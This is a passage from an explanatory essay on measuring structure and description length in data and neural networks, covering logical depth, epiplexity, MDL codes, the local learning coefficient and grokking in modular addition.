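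Vitányi proves that at every length there are strings that consist almost entirely of rule, though Kolmogorov questioned whether they occur in nature. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that Chaitin's limit on proofs of complexity also applies to sophistication, so nobody can prove that a particular string has a rule much longer than that limit. The limit is often no more than a few thousand bits, while leading AI models hold terabytes.

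### Logical depth

A short rule can take a huge amount of computation to apply. Charles Bennett defined the logical depth of a string as the running time of the fastest program that prints it and is at most a few bits longer than the shortest such program. He allowed the extra bits because a slightly longer program may run much faster.

All three strings in the table are shallow. A program can quickly print the zeros, correct the alternating digits, or copy the coin tosses from a list. A list of the best moves in a million chess positions is probably deep. A short program could work out the moves from the rules of chess by searching every continuation, but it would take longer than anyone could wait, and nobody knows a fast program that is nearly as short.

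*A Unified Paradigm of Organized Complexity and Semantic Information Theory* (2016) objects that some highly organised objects have little depth, because the program spells out their organisation directly instead of developing it through a long computation. Depth also doesn't measure how long the rule is.

Ay and colleagues nevertheless found that depth and effective complexity are closely connected. Apart from some technical exceptions, once a string's effective complexity exceeds roughly the logarithm of its length, its depth is astronomically large. For a million-digit string, this threshold is about 20 bits plus a constant. So if a nearly shortest program can print a string in any reasonable time, the string has almost no effective complexity. Anything we are likely to produce therefore contains very little rule under measures that assume unlimited computing time.

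### Pseudorandom strings

A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short random seed into a long string that looks random. Suppose a generator turns a 256-bit seed into a million digits. The generator and the seed together might take a few thousand bits, so the Kolmogorov complexity of the output is low. The output's logical depth is also low, because the generator runs quickly.

Someone who doesn't know the seed could in principle try all 2^256 possibilities, but no computer could finish the search. A generator is cryptographically secure if no reasonably fast test can distinguish its output from coin tosses with more than a negligible advantage. A test is "reasonably fast" if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the seed's length. Cryptographers believe such generators exist, but nobody has proved it. If they exist, their output is simple to anyone with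 unlimited time but looks like noise to everyone else.

A limited observer can also find more to learn than an unlimited one. Finzi and colleagues discuss AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. The rules of chess and the learning method fit into a small program, so by Kolmogorov's measure the trained network contains very little information. Yet its weights take up megabytes, and it plays better than any person.

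### Epiplexity

Finzi and colleagues propose to measure structure relative to an observer's computing time. They call their measure epiplexity, short for "epistemic complexity". Suppose a source produces data X, and consider only programs P that can calculate the probability of any data set, and generate samples, within T steps. Let P* be the program that minimises

|P| + the average of log₂ (1/P(X)),

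where |P| is the length of the program. The epiplexity of X is |P*|, and its time-bounded entropy is the average number of bits still needed to encode the data with P*. These are the model and data parts of two-part MDL, with a time limit on the model and an average over everything the source might produce.

Finzi and colleagues prove that the output of a secure pseudorandom generator is almost entirely noise to a time-limited observer. If the chance of detecting the generator is negligible, a million digits have a time-bounded entropy of at least about 999,998 bits, and their epiplexity is at most a small constant. They also prove that epiplexity can grow without limit, but the proof guarantees only logarithmic growth in the length of the data. The claim that real data contain a lot of structure therefore depends on measurements.

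They estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. The simpler method, based on the prequential code, takes the area between the loss curve and the final loss as the model's description length. This isn't a strict bound, because it subtracts one overestimate from another. In their more rigorous method, requential coding, a student network learns from text that a teacher network generates. The sender transmits only what the receiver needs, given the student's predictions, to recreate that text. The number of bits this takes is roughly the average amount by which the student's surprisal exceeds the teacher's. The receiver can then repeat the training and obtain the same student. With either method, the researchers look for the network size and amount of training that give the shortest total description within the time limit.

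The prequential estimates are usually several times larger than the requential ones, but the two methods tend to rank data sets similarly. Comparisons between data sets are therefore more reliable than the absolute figures.

### Experiments on epiplexity

Finzi and colleagues first used cellular automata, which are rows of cells that each contain 0 or 1. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell based on its own value and its two neighbours' values. There are 256 such rules, so naming one takes eight bits. The networks had to predict the values in a row of 64 cells after 48 steps.

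| Rule | What happened in training | Epiplexity | Time-bounded entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | The loss fell quickly and levelled off | Low | Low |
| 30 | The loss didn't fall | Low | High |
| 54 | The loss fell slowly throughout | High | Medium |

The programs that generated the data were almost identical, so their length could not have predicted these differences. Rule 54 produces patterns that move along the row and collide, and a network can learn to recognise them instead of calculating every step.

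In another experiment with rule 54, some networks wrote out the intermediate steps. They did worse than networks that predicted the final row directly when they had little computing power, but better above a certain amount. At that point their estimated epiplexity fell abruptly, probably because they had learned the simple rule itself. On Wilkenfeld's definition, the network with the simple rule understands the automaton better, since it predicts at least as well from a shorter representation. High epiplexity therefore isn't a sign of deep understanding, since it may mean that the observer lacks the computing power for the simplest explanation.

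A predictor may also need abilities that the source of the data never used. Finzi and colleagues cite Sutskever's example of a detective story, in which the writer can choose the murderer first but the reader has to work out who it was. In their experimental version, a program generated a sequence from a table of the probabilities of what follows each of eight symbols. The network saw the sequence and part of the table, and it learned to use the probabilities it had and estimate the missing ones from the sequence. Epiplexity was higher when part of the table was missing than when all or none of it was. This supports Sutskever's claim that prediction can require inference, but only for an easy kind of inference. When the networks had to deduce hidden cells of an automaton under rule 30, the computing power required grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells.

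The order of the data matters too. The researchers trained networks on chess games written with the final position either before or after the moves. Putting the position first made the games harder to predict but gave higher epiplexity. After further training, the networks that saw the position first did about as well as the others on chess puzzles and clearly better at judging which side was ahead.

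Among natural data, web text had the highest epiplexity, followed by chess games and then small photographs. More than 99% of the information in the photographs was noise to the networks. Finzi and colleagues suggest that text's higher epiplexity helps explain why training on it transfers to so many other tasks. But re-encoding images as larger visual units raised their estimated epiplexity considerably, so the estimate depends on the format of the images as well as their content.

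They also reanalysed a method that chooses training text by favouring sources on which the loss is falling fastest. The method led to higher epiplexity and better results on other tasks. The higher epiplexity is almost automatic, since a fast-falling loss tends to enlarge the area they use to estimate it.

Epiplexity doesn't guarantee success on any particular task, because the structure a network learns may be irrelevant to it. A more serious problem for measuring understanding is that the estimates count arbitrary facts as structure. If a network learned the details of the 20 million people Allen-Zhu and Li invented, at 48 bits per person, the estimate would rise by nearly a billion bits. Under sophistication, those details would count as noise, because they are typical of random choices. But a network that reads each passage separately can keep them only in its weights, where the estimate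 counts them as structure.

### McAllister and his critics

These measures all assume that data have a pattern to separate from the noise. *Compressibility and the Algorithmic Theory of Laws* (2019) quotes the physicist Paul Davies as saying that a scientist's job is to find a suitable compression of the data. His example is the positions of the planets over time, which Newton's laws link to their positions and velocities at a single moment. The philosopher James McAllister rejected this view in 2003, arguing that empirical data can't be compressed because every measurement also reflects disturbances that follow no pattern.

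Charles Twardy, Steve Gardner and David Dowe replied that this is a mistake, and gave theoretical arguments and evidence from data. They were right, because noise limits how far we can compress data but doesn't prevent compression. The alternating string has 100,000 random errors and still shrinks by more than half. McAllister answered them in *Algorithmic Compression of Empirical Data* (2005), but the string can be compressed however we explain the errors.

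McAllister made a better argument in another 2003 paper, which criticised effective complexity. He argued that we can divide the same data into pattern and noise in many ways, and that the choice depends on what investigators want to know. For example, in the early nineteenth century someone compiling a rough almanac could have treated small irregularities in the orbit of Uranus as noise. Astronomers who treated them as a pattern worked out where to look for an unknown planet, and found Neptune in 1846.

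Twardy, Gardner and Dowe's reply also suggests an answer to this. They use minimum message length, a close relative of MDL, and argue that the theory that compresses the data best is also the most probable. If adding Neptune shortens the description of the whole record, the irregularities were not just noise, regardless of what the almanac maker wanted. This answer works for people who agree on a code and want to explain the whole record, but it doesn't show that everyone should want to explain it.

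Effective complexity already allows for such differences. Ay and colleagues imagine a scientist who thinks it matters that a physical constant is close to 1/137. She accepts only theories that make this value likely, so she will tend to find a higher effective complexity than a colleague who considers the value an accident.

### Data, observer or purpose?

With unlimited time and a fixed language, the structure function depends only on the data. For the alternating string with errors, its graph has one steep drop, and almost anyone would divide rule from noise there. But Vereshchagin and Vitányi prove that, within obvious limits, for any shape of graph there is a string that produces it. A graph may therefore have several drops, as a weather record's might if it contained seasons, slower climate cycles and passing storms. MDL would place the division at the last drop that shortened the total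 description, but a farmer who only needs to know when to plant could stop at the first.

An observer's resources determine which drops in description length they can find. Someone with the key can read an encrypted letter as ordinary text, but the same data looks like noise to everyone else. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) gives a similar example, in which a simulator of market crises can teach a risk model a lot, but the epiplexity of the simulator's output can fall sharply if the model receives its code.

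Purpose also determines which errors matter. Vitányi's example is a sound format that discards frequencies people can't hear, which a bat researcher might want to keep. A claim about how much of the data is rule can therefore be objectively true or false only after we have specified the language, the time limit and the errors that count.

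## How can the description length of a trained network be measured?

Training doesn't change the number of weights in a neural network, so counting them doesn't measure how much the network has learned. Counting them also overstates L(M), the number of bits needed to state the model. At 32 bits per weight, Blier and Ollivier's million-weight network takes about 200 times as many bits as a plain list of the 50,000 training labels in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes.

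Much of the excess is precision that doesn't affect the predictions. Some of it records the arbitrary order of the neurons. We can rearrange a layer's 1,000 neurons, along with their connections, in 1,000! ways without changing any output, so about 8,530 bits of the list only specify which arrangement we have. Training also starts from random weights, and where it has barely changed a weight, the list mostly records that weight's random starting value.

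### Rounding, pruning and factorising the weights

The most direct remedy is to simplify the weights before listing them. Quantisation rounds every weight to one of a few permitted values, so with 16 values each weight takes four bits. Pruning sets some weights to zero. Low-rank coding replaces a large table of weights with two smaller tables whose product approximates it. If the product of a 1,000-by-50 table and a 50-by-1,000 table is close enough to a 1,000-by-1,000 table, we can list 100,000 numbers instead of a million.

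To measure this, researchers choose how much extra loss they will tolerate and look for the strongest compression that stays within that limit. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) did this with Pythia language models that have 14 million to 6.9 billion weights. They rounded the weights more and more coarsely until the loss had risen by 0.5 nats (about 0.7 bits) per token.

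These methods measure the network itself, but they give only an upper bound on L(M), and each detects a single kind of regularity. For example, a short formula could generate a table of weights that takes many different values and isn't close to any product of narrow tables. The result also depends on the text used to measure the loss, since a network can lose a rare ability while its average loss hardly changes. Researchers often retrain what remains after pruning, so they measure a different network.

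### Variational codes

In 1993 Geoffrey Hinton and Drew van Camp proposed a code that gives each weight only as much precision as it needs. The sender and receiver first agree on a prior α, a probability distribution over possible weights. Training then produces a second distribution β, usually a bell curve for each weight, whose width shows how much that weight can vary without harming the predictions. The total length is

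KL(β‖α) + the average of L(D|M) over weights drawn from β,

where KL(β‖α) is the average of log₂(β(*w*)/α(*w*)) over the same weights. This first term is the model's share.

The justification is called the bits-back argument. The sender uses a string of random bits to pick exact weights from β, and sends those weights in the code based on α. Once the receiver also has the data, the receiver can work out β and recover the random bits. Those bits could have carried another message, so the sender subtracts their number from the description length.

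Suppose the prior is a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.05, as in Blier and Ollivier's experiments. A weight that can vary over that whole distribution takes no bits. A weight that has to be near 0.05, with a standard deviation of 0.005, takes 3.3 bits, and making it ten times more precise adds another 3.3.

Blier and Ollivier tried this code on MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits. With the true labels, about half of the description length was information in the weights. With random labels, the weights' share fell to zero and the total rose to the length of a plain list of the labels. Ordinary training can memorise random labels perfectly, but no code can shorten them appreciably, which can be proved by a counting argument. Any reduction in L(D|M) from memorising them must therefore be offset by an increase in L(M).

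The usual variational code treats the weights as independent, so it can't exploit patterns across them. It also requires training a network specifically to suit the code, so it doesn't measure networks trained in the ordinary way.

### Prequential codes

The prequential code, which sends only the data and lets the receiver repeat the training, gave much shorter description lengths. Retraining after every item would take too long, so Blier and Ollivier encoded the labels in blocks and retrained after each block.

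| Code for the labels | MNIST (bits) | Test accuracy | CIFAR-10 (bits) | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain list | 199,000 | 10% | 166,000 | 10% |
| All weights at 32 bits | over 8.6 million | 98.4% | over 428 million | 92.9% |
| Compressed weights | over 400,000 | 98.4% | over 14 million | 93.3% |
| Variational | 22,200 | 98.2% | 89,000 | 66.5% |
| Prequential | 4,100 | 99.5% | 45,300 | 93.3% |

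Each row uses different networks, and the rows for listed and compressed weights leave out the bits for the labels. The paper's text gives slightly worse variational results for MNIST (24,100 bits and 95.5% accuracy). These points don't affect the main finding, that a large network and the labels can be encoded together in far fewer bits than a plain list of the labels takes.

For the coin, the two-part and prequential codes were almost equal in length. The theorem that predicts this assumes different parameters always give different predictions, which isn't true of networks. Blier and Ollivier leave the size of the gap as an open problem. They suggest training may fail to find the best β, or separate bell curves may be too crude to describe the weights that fit the data.

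Both codes can give longer lengths with large networks than with small ones. The variational code gave its shortest lengths with small networks, and under the prequential code a large network may predict badly at first, which adds to the total length. One network trained on CIFAR-10 predicted better than chance after 1,000 photographs, but needed 5,000 before its total code length fell below that of a plain list of the labels. Switching from a small network to a large one partway through avoids much of this extra length.

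Researchers estimate L(M) alone as the area between the loss curve and the final loss. Finzi and colleagues point out that, even if this area were the right length, a receiver might not be able to decode such a short description in the time the original training took. Their requential code has a known decoding time but typically takes two to ten times as long to compute. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) adds that neither method naturally provides a quantity that takes little compute and that training could minimise directly on each batch.

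In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) prove that the area, which they call the regret, is on average at least the length of the trained weights in a particular code. The code covers all the networks that the same training procedure would produce from the same inputs if the source had supplied different labels, and it gives likelier networks shorter codewords. The proof assumes that the network fits its training labels well without revealing exactly what they were, which nobody can check directly.

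Their code also gives "description length" an unusual meaning. Once we subtract any randomness in the training itself, the length can't exceed the uncertainty about the labels that remains when the inputs are known. If every photograph had only one possible label, this length would be zero, no matter how complicated the rule connecting photographs to labels was. So a short length in this sense isn't evidence of compact rules.

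In their experiments, the regret had a correlation of 0.92 with the gap between training and test performance across 540 networks on CIFAR-10. Much of this correlation arises because the two quantities are calculated in similar ways. The regret adds up the losses on photographs the network hasn't yet learned from and subtracts its final loss on the training photographs. The regret also depends on how the network was trained, so two networks could end with the same weights but have different regrets if one learned faster.

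### Training in a random subspace

In 2018 Chunyuan Li and three colleagues found a way to train a network by adjusting far fewer numbers than it has weights. They first fix a random starting point θ₀ in the space of all possible weights, and a random table W. Training can then change only a short list of coordinates φ, and the weights are

θ = θ₀ + Wφ.

This method increases the number of coordinates until the network performs about 90% as well as one trained without restrictions. A receiver who knows the random seed can regenerate θ₀ and W, so the sender transmits only the seed and the coordinates.

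For LeNet, a small image classifier, 290 coordinates were enough to reach 90% accuracy on MNIST. Blier and Ollivier convert this to 9,280 bits at 32 bits per coordinate. On CIFAR-10, 2,900 coordinates, or 92,800 bits, gave 70% accuracy. These lengths don't include the bits needed to encode the labels, which would add considerably to the total at these accuracies.

The number of coordinates is often called the intrinsic dimension of the task, but it isn't directly related to the number of dimensions a network's activations occupy. It also describes a network trained inside the subspace, not the one ordinary training would produce. The count also depends heavily on the starting point. Urdshals and colleagues mention an experiment in which 200 numbers were enough to adapt RoBERTa, a language model with 335 million weights, to a new task at 90% of full performance. Those numbers describe only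 the adaptation, so the receiver must already have RoBERTa's original weights.

### One network, two lengths

Suppose a network trained in this way has 50,000 weights and 290 coordinates. We can describe it by listing its weights or by sending the seed and the coordinates.

| Description of the same network | Calculation | Length (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Every weight | 50,000 × 32 | 1,600,000 |
| Every weight, rounded to 16 values | 50,000 × 4 | 200,000 |
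| Seed and coordinates | 64 + 290 × 32 | 9,344 |

The first and last descriptions produce the same weights, but one is about 170 times as long as the other. Each weight is a random starting value plus a random mixture of the 290 coordinates, so the list looks like 50,000 unrelated numbers. The seed regenerates all the random parts. Someone who had the list but not the seed would have no practical way to find the short description, just as nobody can distinguish the output of a good pseudorandom generator from random numbers.

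Even 9,344 bits is only an upper bound. If the network still worked with its coordinates rounded to eight bits, the total would fall to 2,384. An ordinary network also starts from a seed, but regenerating the trained network from that seed requires the training data, which usually takes far more bits than the weights. A high measured description length may therefore mean that the network is complex, or just that we don't know a shorter description.

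### The local learning coefficient

Grünwald's rule of (*k*/2) log₂ *n* bits for *k* parameters assumes that every parameter affects the predictions. Singular learning theory, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, drops this assumption. The weight settings near the trained one that raise the loss by at most a small amount ε form a region. As ε shrinks, its volume shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ, where λ is the local learning coefficient. Specifying the region takes about λ log₂(1/ε) bits, so a network with a small λ has a short description.

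For example, if the loss rises by *w*₁² + *w*₂² as two weights move away from their best values, the region is a disc whose area is proportional to ε, so λ is 1. If the second weight has no effect on the loss, the region is a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, so λ is 1/2. For *n* observations, the right ε is about 1/*n*. With a million observations, the first pair of weights therefore takes about 20 bits and the second pair about 10.

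Urdshals and colleagues prove that some two-part code achieves this saving in general. This code is longer than one based on the true probabilities by λ log *n*, apart from smaller terms. When every parameter matters, λ is *k*/2, which gives Grünwald's rule. The theorem assumes that the observations are independent, that some setting of the weights gives the true probabilities exactly, and that *n* is very large.

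Nobody can calculate λ exactly for a large language model, so researchers estimate it. They repeatedly nudge the weights at random, while pulling them back towards their trained values and towards low loss, and then multiply the average rise in loss by a constant. The estimate for the largest Pythia model took about three and a half hours on one high-end processor.

Checkpoints (snapshots saved during training) with a higher estimated λ were less compressible by rounding, as they needed more permitted values per weight to stay within the loss limit. Straight lines fitted this relationship with an R² of at least 0.98, where 1 is a perfect fit. The theory predicts a straight line for the number of *bits* per weight, which is the logarithm of the number of permitted values, but over a narrow range both relationships can look straight.

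This is weaker support than an R² of 0.98 suggests, because the researchers fitted the lines to selected ranges of checkpoints and both quantities generally rise during training. When they plotted the number of values against the training step instead of λ, the curves looked much the same. Low-rank coding gave a similar but looser pattern, which flattened late in training for the largest model. The pruning results were too irregular to compare with λ.

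The estimates also depend on settings such as the strength of the pull, and the theoretically recommended setting was too unstable to use. Urdshals and colleagues say the estimates may be systematically wrong. For now, λ is more useful for comparing checkpoints of one network than for stating L(M) in bits. It does measure the network itself, relative to an architecture that sender and receiver already share.

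### Generalisation bounds

A short description can also guarantee that a network will do well on new data. There are at most 2^L descriptions of exactly L bits, so when L is small, few networks have the chance to fit the training data by luck. If the sender and receiver fix the code in advance and the *n* training examples are independent, then with probability at least 1 − δ

error on new data ≤ training error + √((L(M) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2*n*).

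For the network with 50,000 weights, trained on 60,000 digits, the 9,344-bit description gives a margin of about 23 percentage points when δ is 1%. If the training error is 10%, the error on new digits is guaranteed to be at most 33%. The full list of weights gives a margin of about 300 points. Researchers call such a bound vacuous, because an error rate can't exceed 100%.

*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the first non-vacuous bounds of this kind for language models. It combines low-rank coding with training in a random subspace, for models with up to about 800 million weights. Larger models got better bounds, and the paper concludes that they can't merely be better at reproducing their training text.

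That conclusion applies only to the compressed models. According to *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024), the earlier bounds were informative only for compressed versions of GPT-2 that wrote ungrammatical text. They treated each document as one data point, so *n* was small and the models' descriptions had to be extremely short. The later paper counts tokens instead and obtains bounds for models with up to 70 billion weights. At two bits per weight, the largest of these takes 140 billion bits to describe, but the bound can still be informative because that length is divided among trillions of tokens. These bounds cover only new text from the same source as the training data.

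Yang and colleagues also derive a generalisation bound from their regret. To make their code valid, they add the bits needed to specify which examples were in the training set. Those bits alone make their bound for deterministic training vacuous, because even with a regret of zero, it allows the network to get every test example wrong.

### A code for every regularity

Each of these codes can miss patterns that another would find. In *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025) look for a code for transformers that would miss none. Transformers are the kind of network behind most current language models. The paper shows how to set a transformer's weights so that it works as an interpreter for computer programs. The program goes into adjustable "prompt tokens" placed before the input. Describing the interpreter takes a fixed number of bits, so a network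 that runs a 500-bit program can be described in 500 bits plus a constant.

A description-length objective is asymptotically optimal if, as the network's permitted size and running time grow, its minimum comes within a constant of the shortest length any two-part code can achieve. Shaw and colleagues prove that such objectives exist for transformers. One is the length of a variational code, which ordinary training can minimise. In this code, each group of weights shares a prior with several peaks, so weights take few bits to encode if they cluster around a few common values.

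The researchers tested this objective on parity, the task of deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. They started one network with random weights and another with weights they had set by hand.

| Starting weights | Objective | Model length (bits) | Accuracy in training | Accuracy on longer strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Ordinary loss | not measured | 100% | 56.4% |
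| Random | Variational code | 2.8 million | 100% | 60.4% |
| Set by hand | Variational code | 870 | 100% | 100% |

The objective strongly favours the short solution, but training from random weights didn't find it. In a simpler experiment, the peaks of the prior merged into one early on, after which clustering no longer saved bits. The theorem guarantees only that a short solution exists, and its constant may be large compared with the descriptions of small networks.

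Shaw and colleagues also found that more familiar methods can come close to the ideal. If a designer rounds the prompt tokens, chooses how many to use and makes all layers share weights, describing a program of |*z*| bits takes at most |*z*| bits plus a logarithmic term and a constant. Without these steps, the bound grows in proportion to the size of the whole network.

### Describing particular content

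Researchers often want to know how a network represents a particular property, such as whether a noun is plural. They used to judge this by how accurately a probe could predict the property from the network's activations, but a powerful enough probe may learn the task on its own. Elena Voita and Ivan Titov's *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how many bits it takes to send the labels to someone who already has the activations, using either a variational or a prequential code.

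Suppose we want to label 10,000 nouns as singular or plural. Listing the labels directly takes 10,000 bits. A probe might reach 97% accuracy after 100 examples with one network and after 5,000 with another. The prequential code will be much shorter for the first network. The code length measures how easily a probe can extract the property, not how many bits the network uses to represent it, and the network may not use the property at all. The method remains in use, for example in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025).

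Sparse autoencoders don't require choosing a property in advance. They are small networks that rewrite another network's activations as combinations of a few "features" from a large dictionary. Developers usually train them to reconstruct the activations accurately while using few features at a time. Ayonrinde and Pearce (2024) object in *Interpretability as Compression* that this favours very large dictionaries with very specific entries. In the extreme, a dictionary could store all 60,000 MNIST training images whole and use one feature per image. But picking one of those entries takes 16 bits, which a count of active features ignores.

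Ayonrinde and Pearce treat the features as a lossy code and look for the shortest accurate description of the activations. On MNIST, the best features were substantial line segments rather than whole digits or tiny fragments. They also require that people can understand each feature separately, since a short code could otherwise be unreadable. Their score applies to our description of the activations, not to the weights that produce them.

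*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) applies the same idea to the weights. Its method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, splits the weights into components that add up to the original network. It looks for a split in which each component is simple and the network needs only a few of them for any one input. This comes closer to measuring the network, although the researcher decides what counts as simple. The paper tests the method only on small artificial networks, and lists the amount of computation it requires and its sensitivity to settings among the problems still to solve.

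Another way to score an explanation of a network is to use it to prove how accurate the network is. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) studies small transformers that pick the largest of several numbers. If there are four numbers from 0 to 63, running the network on all 16.8 million possible inputs proves its accuracy. Someone who knows that the network pays most attention to the largest number and then copies it can check those two steps instead, in far fewer cases. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes how this method scores both the accuracy and the simplicity of an explanation, since a faithful explanation gives a tighter guarantee and a simpler one takes less computing to verify.

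The experiments gave preliminary evidence that understanding a mechanism shortens the proof. The main obstacle was small errors with no pattern, because a proof must allow for the worst case of each one, and these allowances add up. Proof length measures our explanation of the network and doesn't count the weights, which are given to the checking program. A short proof shows that a short explanation is good enough, but a long proof may only mean that nobody has found the mechanism.

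| Method | What it encodes | Where it misleads | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding, pruning, low-rank coding | A simplified copy of the weights | Finds one kind of regularity and depends on the loss limit | The network, as an upper bound |
| Variational code | A range for each weight, and the data | Usually treats weights as independent | A network trained to suit the code |
| Prequential code | The data, predicted during training | Counts slow learning as model length | The network and its training together |
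| Random subspace | A seed and a few coordinates | Accepts lower accuracy | A network trained in the subspace |
| Local learning coefficient | The region of nearly equivalent weights | Estimates depend on the settings | The network, relative to its architecture |
| Generalisation bounds | A compressed network | Can be informative for very long descriptions if data are plentiful | The compressed network |
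| Asymptotically optimal code | Weights, with short codes for short programs | Training may miss the short solution | The network, up to a constant |
| MDL probing | Labels, given the activations | The network may not use the property | How easily we can extract a property |
| Sparse autoencoders | Activations, as a few features | Loses detail and ignores the weights | Our description of the activations |
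| Weight decomposition | Weights, as a sum of components | Depends on what counts as simple | The network, divided up by our criteria |
| Compact proofs | An argument about accuracy | A long proof may reflect our ignorance | Our explanation of the network |

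## Does a network's description get shorter when it learns a general rule?

Addition modulo 113 works like addition on a clock with 113 hours. After 112 the count returns to 0, so 100 + 50 is 37. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums, and each answer takes about 6.8 bits, so a table of all the answers takes roughly 87,000 bits. The rule can be written in Python as (a+b)%113, which takes 72 bits at eight bits per character. A network that learned the rule should therefore have a much shorter description than one that stored the table. Because the rule is known, researchers can watch a network learn it and check whether the description shrinks.

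### Grokking

In 2022 Alethea Power and four colleagues trained small transformers on tasks of this kind, showing them only some of the sums. The networks soon got every training example right but stayed close to chance on the rest. Much later, their accuracy on the unseen sums rose sharply. The researchers called this grokking, after a word for deep understanding in a Robert Heinlein novel. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) report in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that one researcher discovered it after forgetting to stop a training run before going on holiday.

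In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied the case of 113 numbers. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the sums, about 3,830, whose answers take around 26,000 bits to memorise. The network had memorised them after about 1,400 passes through the training set, but its accuracy on the other 70% approached 100% only after around 10,000.

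### How the trained network adds

Nanda and colleagues worked out the algorithm from the network's weights. It turns numbers into angles, which also start again after a full turn.

1. The first layer places each number *a* on a circle at the angle *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/113, and records the cosine and sine of that angle. The whole number *k* is the frequency. The network they studied most closely used five circles, with frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.
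2. The middle layers combine the two inputs using the identity cos *w*(*a*+*b*) = cos *wa* cos *wb* − sin *wa* sin *wb*, and a similar one for the sine. This gives the angle for *a* + *b*. Subtracting 113 from *a* + *b* would leave the angle unchanged, so the network never has to do the subtraction.
3. For every possible answer *c*, the last layers compute cos *w*(*a*+*b*−*c*), which reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is correct.
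4. The network adds up the results from the five circles and picks the answer with the highest total.

A single circle would leave too little margin between the right answer and some wrong ones. At frequency 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, while the right answer scores 1. At frequency 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990. If all five circles count equally, the wrong answer's total is about 1.4 and the right answer's is 5.

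To check this account, the researchers removed frequencies from the network's outputs. Removing any of the five raised the loss sharply, but removing everything else reduced it by 70%. Naming five of the 56 distinct frequencies takes about 22 bits, so a program that followed these steps would be short, though longer than the line of Python.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that simpler networks without attention use every available frequency, and so more circles. The description of their rule isn't necessarily longer, since "use all of them" takes fewer bits than a list of five frequencies, but the rule is spread over many more directions in the weights.

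### The rule forms before the jump

Nanda and colleagues also used the five frequencies to track the two solutions separately during training. They kept only those frequencies in the outputs to test how well the circuit works alone, and removed them to test how well the memorised answers do.

Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, the circuit formed while performance on unseen sums hardly changed. Performance then jumped between 9,400 and 14,000 passes, as the memorised answers disappeared. The network therefore contained both the rule and many of the memorised answers for thousands of passes, so we shouldn't expect its description to become short until those answers are gone.

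### Measuring complexity during training

A network of this design has about 226,000 weights. At 32 bits each, listing them takes 7.2 million bits, both before and after grokking. DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024), in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, looked for a shorter description at each stage of training. They combined low-rank coding with rounding and compressed the result with bzip2, an ordinary file compressor. They searched for the settings that gave the smallest file while changing the loss by less than one nat (about 1.4 bits) per answer.

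For addition, subtraction, multiplication and division modulo 113, the file describing the network grew while the network memorised examples and shrank as it generalised. Networks trained without regularisation (pressure towards simpler solutions) memorised the examples but never generalised, and their files generally stayed large.

The theory predicts this result, but the lengths are only loose upper bounds. DeMoss and colleagues say their method compresses 30 to 40 times better than naive approaches. For 7.2 million bits of weights, that would leave roughly 180,000 to 240,000 bits, at least twice the length of the complete table. The method can detect that a network has become simpler, but the descriptions it produces are still much longer than the rule. It also needs both of its simplifications. With rounding alone, the rise and fall didn't appear for addition and subtraction in networks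 trained with weight decay, a common form of regularisation that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. The researchers' own regularisation penalised high rank and added noise to the weights, which made the networks easier to compress with this method.

In *Grokking*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) report a similar fall in a much larger, 48-layer transformer trained on arithmetic modulo 97. They sorted the weights into four groups by value, cut the weight tables into 4-by-4 blocks and added up the estimated complexities of the distinct blocks. The total stayed high during memorisation and dropped steeply between steps 1,000 and 10,000, when the network began to generalise. By the end of training, they could skip the attention heads in the middle third of the layers with almost no effect on accuracy. They estimated each block's complexity from the outputs of many tiny programs, the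 method that Vitányi criticises for very short strings. The fall is therefore stronger evidence that the weights had become repetitive than it is for any particular number of bits.

### Does the fall come before or after generalisation?

Mehendale and Chopra (2026) examined the timing more closely in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* by measuring effective rank, which is roughly the number of independent directions that a table of weights uses. A table that uses *k* directions equally has an effective rank of *k*. Fewer directions allow a shorter low-rank code, although effective rank isn't itself a length in bits.

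They trained 29 transformers that grokked on addition modulo 97. Every network memorised its examples within 250 steps, but they reached 95% accuracy on unseen sums at very different times, between steps 6,500 and 21,000. Effective rank fell most steeply about 900 steps after the 95% mark on average, however late that mark came. If memorising had triggered the compression, the fall would have come at about the same step in every network. The fall usually began while accuracy on unseen sums was already rising. Over the same part of training, effective rank fell by about 60% in these networks and by only 15–23% in seven that memorised without generalising.

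Other measurements give different timings. *At-Grok Is Not Converged* (Truong, 2026) found that the effective rank of the first layer kept falling long after generalisation. In simple networks without attention, the effective rank at the jump was three to five times its final value. In a transformer, 87% of the fall was complete by the jump, but this dropped to 25% when LayerNorm, a step that rescales a network's activations, was added. *A Two-Phase Perspective on Deep Learning Dynamics* (2025) describes a different kind of compression, in which hidden layers lose information about their inputs. It begins around the time a network reaches perfect accuracy on its training examples.

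| Study | What it measures | When it falls |
|---|---|---|
| *A Two-Phase Perspective on Deep Learning Dynamics* | Information about the inputs | From about the end of memorisation |
| DeMoss and colleagues | Compressed size of the weights | During generalisation |
| Zhang and colleagues | Estimated complexity of blocks of weights | During generalisation |
| Mehendale and Chopra, transformers | Effective rank | Mostly just after the 95% mark |
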